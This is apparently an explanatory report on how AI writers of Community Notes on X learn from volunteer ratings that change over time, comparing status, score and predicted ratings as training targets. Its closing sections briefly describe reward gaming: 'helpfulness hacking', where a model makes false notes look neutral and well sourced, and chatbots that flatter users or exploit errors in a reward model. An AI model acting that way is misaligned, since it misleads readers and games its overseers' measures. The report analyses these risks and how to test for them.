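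Chatbot developers have combined the two kinds of signal in the same way. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) trained reward models to predict immediate events, such as whether the user would continue the conversation, and then measured whether users came back over 30 days. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) rewards answers likely to get a "Love" reaction, a fast signal chosen because it correlates with long-term retention, but warns that this reward alone would mainly favour a positive tone. That correlation was measured on existing models, and training can break it, as it did in the marketplace, by producing answers that people love at first and regret later, so the developer has to keep checking it. Retention can also be a poor proxy for whether the advice was good, because people may keep returning to a chatbot that flatters them.

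A slow test can become a target if a developer uses it to choose among many models. GitHub tried nearly thirty candidates over one summer before it found a replacement for its May model. If thirty candidates are equally good, the top scorer will still appear about two standard errors better than average by luck. Testing the winner again on new users would show how much of its lead was real, but would require another wait.

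## What do AI writers learn from community ratings that can change?

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, combines the verdicts of many volunteers, who write and rate short corrections, called notes, to misleading posts. AI systems have also been able to submit notes since September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from X's own team, reports that the team's AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026. Parts of this system learn from the volunteers' verdicts, which can change for weeks after a note appears.

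### From draft to locked status

1. Someone drafts a note. People can do this as soon as they see a post. AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have questioned, for example by requesting a note or asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true.
2. Other contributors rate the note "Helpful" (1), "Somewhat Helpful" (0.5) or "Not Helpful" (0). According to De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, the scoring program needs at least five ratings.
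3. The program calculates a helpfulness score and assigns one of three statuses: Currently Rated Helpful, Currently Rated Not Helpful or Needs More Ratings. Readers see only notes with the first status. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to get it.
4. The program recalculates as ratings come in, so a note can gain or lose its status. The status locks after two weeks without changes.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) found that 83.3% of notes had stayed at "Needs More Ratings" throughout, meaning they had not received a verdict.

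### How the score rewards agreement

The program predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(u) is the rater's leniency. The factor f(u) is the rater's viewpoint, which in practice roughly follows the political left and right, and f(n) measures how much the note appeals to one side. The term i(n) is the note's helpfulness score.

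The program chooses values by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for μ and the i terms and 0.03 for the factors. The penalty for a high score is therefore five times the penalty for an equally large factor, so the program attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can.

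This example uses three invented notes with ten ratings each. Each rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1 and would give an average note 0.5. The real program estimates the raters' values along with the notes', but this example keeps the raters' values fixed.

| Ratings | Factor f(n) | Score i(n) |
|---|---|---|
| Five raters from each side, all "Helpful" | 0 | 0.49 |
| Ten raters from one side, all "Helpful" | 0.42 | 0.08 |
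| Five "Helpful" from one side, five "Not Helpful" from the other | 0.50 | 0 |

The first two notes have unanimous approval. The score and the factor could explain the second note's approval equally well, and the penalties assign one part of it to the score for every five to the factor.

Suppose X now displays the first note and 20 more people rate it, ten from each side. If one side finds it helpful and the other doesn't, its score drops from 0.49 to 0.17, even though its text is the same.

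### Verdicts that change before the lock

Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024, and 30.2% of them later lost helpful status. Once a note appeared, it received many more ratings, which became more favourable among raters who usually agreed with its author and more hostile among those who usually disagreed. Notes on health or politics and notes on posts by influential authors were more likely to disappear. A model trained on final status may therefore learn to avoid subjects on which notes attract opposition, as well as to write better notes.

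Many status changes come quickly. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that 20.6% of 6,757 posts with a helpful note had a further status change within 48 hours, and that notes that lost helpful status typically did so after about 15.5 hours. Some changes result from campaigns. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that gained helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it. The person whose post carried the note then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and it lost the status after about a day.

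X tries to prevent short-lived verdicts. A March 2025 change to its documentation describes a model that predicts which notes will lose helpful status. X holds every note for at least 30 minutes before showing it, and can hold notes the model flags as likely to lose that status for up to three hours to collect more ratings.

Most of these changes are revised verdicts on an unchanged text. The later verdict comes from more people, but it isn't necessarily better, since some of them came because the note was already on display. A note can also go out of date. For example, if it gives an early death toll for an earthquake and the toll rises after the lock, its "helpful" label becomes stale.

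### What the Community Writer takes from ratings

Miller and colleagues describe several uses of ratings, and only some of them involve training a model.

| Part of the system | Task | Verdicts it uses |
|---|---|---|
| CN Grok | Researches and writes notes | Extra training on what people found helpful before |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Blocks drafts unlikely to become helpful | Extra training on Community Notes data |
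| Notable Post Model | Chooses posts that deserve a note | Whether any note on a past post became helpful |
| Recent Context Rejector | Blocks drafts that repeat recent mistakes | 200 recent notes and their outcomes, placed in its prompt |
| Deletion Model | Withdraws notes that are doing badly | Ratings so far, grouped by the raters' viewpoints |

A second writing model, Grok 4.20, relies on a detailed prompt. The paper does not specify CN Grok's training algorithm or reward, so it is unclear whether CN Grok learns from final statuses, scores or individual ratings.

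When verdicts change, it matters whether a system was trained on the notes or reads them in its prompt. The Recent Context Rejector's prompt includes the 100 latest helpful notes and the 100 latest that contributors judged unhelpful or that the system deleted because of their ratings. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced helpful notes for about 130 posts a day, so the helpful examples probably go back less than a day. Some of them will soon lose their helpful status, but the program can then replace them in the prompt. A model trained on the same notes would keep what it had learned from them until its developers retrained it.

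The deleted notes are a more lasting problem. The Deletion Model can withdraw a note after three ratings if it is confident enough, and the note is then used as an example of failure. Some of these notes might have recovered, but contributors no longer see them, so nobody will find out. The system affects which verdicts it will later learn from, like the bank that investigates only suspicious payments. It could measure the error by leaving up a few randomly chosen notes that it would otherwise delete.

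The better-known idea of reinforcement learning from community feedback is a proposal from 2025. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, suggest the following steps:

1. Train a reward model to predict how different kinds of rater would judge a note.
2. Combine the predicted ratings into the note's expected helpfulness score.
3. Use that score as the reward when training the AI writer.

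Several members of X's team co-wrote the paper, but it reports no experiment, and the 2026 paper does not state that CN Grok uses the method. X's Keith Coleman mentions "continuous learning from community feedback" in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), but the phrase describes an aim rather than a training method. X forbids outside developers to use its content to train or fine-tune foundation models, though they can use the ratings to improve their prompts and filters.

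### A late note gets fewer ratings

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached helpful status | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Reached not-helpful status | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
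| Median time to helpful status, for notes that reached it | 7.38 hours | 5.90 hours |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Li and Bakker warn against concluding from the first row that people write better notes than the AI. The AI could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts where both wrote notes, 66% of the human notes came first. Later notes are shown to contributors for less time and less prominently, so they collect fewer ratings. The scoring penalty is the same for every note, and a note with few ratings has less evidence to outweigh it. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) also found that notes written longer after a post were less likely to reach helpful status and took longer to do so.

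The researchers tried several ways to remove the effect of timing. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of the AI's notes and 27.0% of people's notes were rated helpful. The 30-rating rule weakens this comparison because X displays notes rated helpful, which brings them more ratings. The rule kept 90% of the AI's helpful notes but only 42% of all its notes, so it raised the AI's success rate partly by removing notes that were not rated helpful.

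Comparing AI and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post avoids that problem. These notes received similar numbers of ratings, and 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human notes reached helpful status. This supports the warning about late submission, although only 190 AI notes could be matched this way. The AI also wrote notes on 783 posts where no person did, and those posts may have attracted less attention regardless of when the notes were submitted.

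The choice of posts can even reverse the ranking of AI and human notes. When De and colleagues counted notes across the whole platform in early 2026, 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes had reached helpful status. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about a post that hardly anyone will see.

The share of notes that reach helpful status also varies by language. *Community Notes* (2025) found that 10.9% of notes reached it in languages with more than 1,000 notes, compared with 7.34% in languages with 100 to 999. In 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, no notes did. The lower rates may reflect a shortage of raters more than poor writing.

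Contributors can write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that X does not allow such notes to receive helpful status. An AI writer trained on status would therefore learn never to confirm a true post, even if readers might find the confirmation useful.

### Does feedback improve a rewritten note?

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions of the notes on 10,600 posts up to 5 May 2026.

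Each version counts as a new note with its own ratings. This makes it easy to match a label to the text that raters saw, as researchers did with Wikipedia's old revisions. But a new version starts with no ratings, and only 40.9% of those who rated a first version also rated the second, while 21.7% rated the fifth.

The final versions scored significantly higher than the first ones, although scores often fell between revisions, and notes with more revisions improved more. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. Among revisions that incorporated a suggestion, scores rose most when contributors had challenged the note's claim, questioned whether the post needed a note, or suggested rewording it. Suggestions that added context or criticised sources had no statistically clear effect.

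De and colleagues plausibly conclude that feedback makes notes more helpful, but part of the gain may be due to chance. The system replaces a version more readily after a "not helpful" verdict, and some versions get that verdict because a few unusually harsh people happened to rate them. The next version would then tend to score higher even if Grok had changed nothing important. The lowest-scoring versions improved most, which also fits this explanation. The regression linking gains to types of suggestion covers only 285 revisions. A clearer test would show the old and new versions to similar groups of raters at the same time.

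Only 1.8% of these collaborative notes earned helpful status, so few reached readers. Even if that figure counts every version separately, no more than about 3% of the posts got a helpful collaborative note. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward from one version to the next, using people who rated both to estimate how opinion had shifted. This would give new versions a faster start, but it would work badly when a revision changes the note's main claim, because the old ratings would concern a different claim.

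### Status, score or predicted ratings?

In the field evaluation, whether human or AI notes did better depended on which possible training target was measured. Human notes did better on status, and the two had almost the same average score. AI notes did better on individual ratings, by about 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale among politically central raters. A developer who trains an AI writer on one of these targets is therefore also choosing what counts as a good note.

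**Final status** decides whether readers see a note, and it does not change after the lock. It is a sensible target for the Notable Post Model, which has to predict where a note will succeed, including whether enough people will rate it. It is too crude for teaching a model to write, because a careful note that four people rated and a poor one that divided 100 people can both end at Needs More Ratings. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes with this status had fewer than ten ratings. Treating all notes with this status as failures would repeat the mistake of counting a click as a lost sale before the customer has had time to buy.

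**The underlying score** distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure, and it gives less weight to approval from only one side. But it is still lower when a note has few ratings, and 23% of the AI notes in the field evaluation had no score. It can also change without any new ratings of the note, because the program re-estimates the raters' viewpoints as they judge other notes. A developer who uses scores should record each score's date and number of ratings.

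**Predicted ratings by kind of rater** use the data most fully. The field evaluation produced 2,946 notes but 108,169 ratings. A reward model could learn from every rating and estimate how a balanced group would rate a note that only one side, or hardly anyone, has seen. It could also compare two drafts for the same post before anyone publishes them, so timing would not favor either one.

Separate predictions also keep information that the score loses. Suppose the model predicts that draft A will get 0.9 from the left and 0.5 from the right, and that draft B will get 0.7 from both. In the simplified calculation above, both drafts would score 0.2 with an evenly mixed crowd. A developer who cares about agreement could reward each draft by the lower of its two predictions, which would favor B.

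No person has given these ratings. A model predicts them after learning from volunteers who chose to rate particular notes, and its predictions for people who stayed away may be wrong. Training an AI writer on these predictions will also favor drafts that the model overrates, just as a chatbot can exploit errors in a simulated customer. Li and colleagues worry that such training would produce bland notes written to offend nobody, and suggest an extra reward for new styles and lines of research.

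No published study seems to have trained otherwise identical AI writers on the three targets. On current evidence, predicted ratings are the best choice for teaching a model to write, provided the developer publishes some of the model's notes and checks their locked status. Those notes should compete with others submitted at about the same time.

### What agreement shows about accuracy

None of the three targets measures accuracy directly, but there is some reason to think that accurate notes do well. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and Chuai and colleagues cite experiments in which small, politically balanced crowds came close to professional fact-checkers. If people who usually disagree both find a note helpful, their approval is less likely to come from party loyalty.

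Raters on both sides can still share a mistake, or trust a source that none of them has opened. An accurate note can also fail because one side dislikes its conclusion, or because raters think the post was an obvious joke. In the field evaluation, raters who had reservations about a note marked it "not needed" in 36.6% of cases for AI notes and 25.7% for human ones. Raters who choose "not needed" are judging the post as much as the note. Li and Bakker found that they often chose it when the AI took jokes, satire or opinions literally.

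The other tags suggest that people preferred the AI's notes for their sources and neutral language, which raters were more likely to praise. There is no sign that raters found fewer errors in them. Among ratings that expressed reservations, about the same share called the note incorrect, at 24.0% for the AI's notes and 22.6% for those written by people.

Training could widen the gap between approval and accuracy. Li and colleagues call this risk "helpfulness hacking", where a model rewarded for approval may learn to make false notes look neutral and well researched. The 97% figure can't rule this out, because the study dates from 2024, before AI writers joined the programme. Before and after each round of training, a developer could test for it by having fact-checkers verify a random sample of the AI's helpful notes without seeing the ratings.
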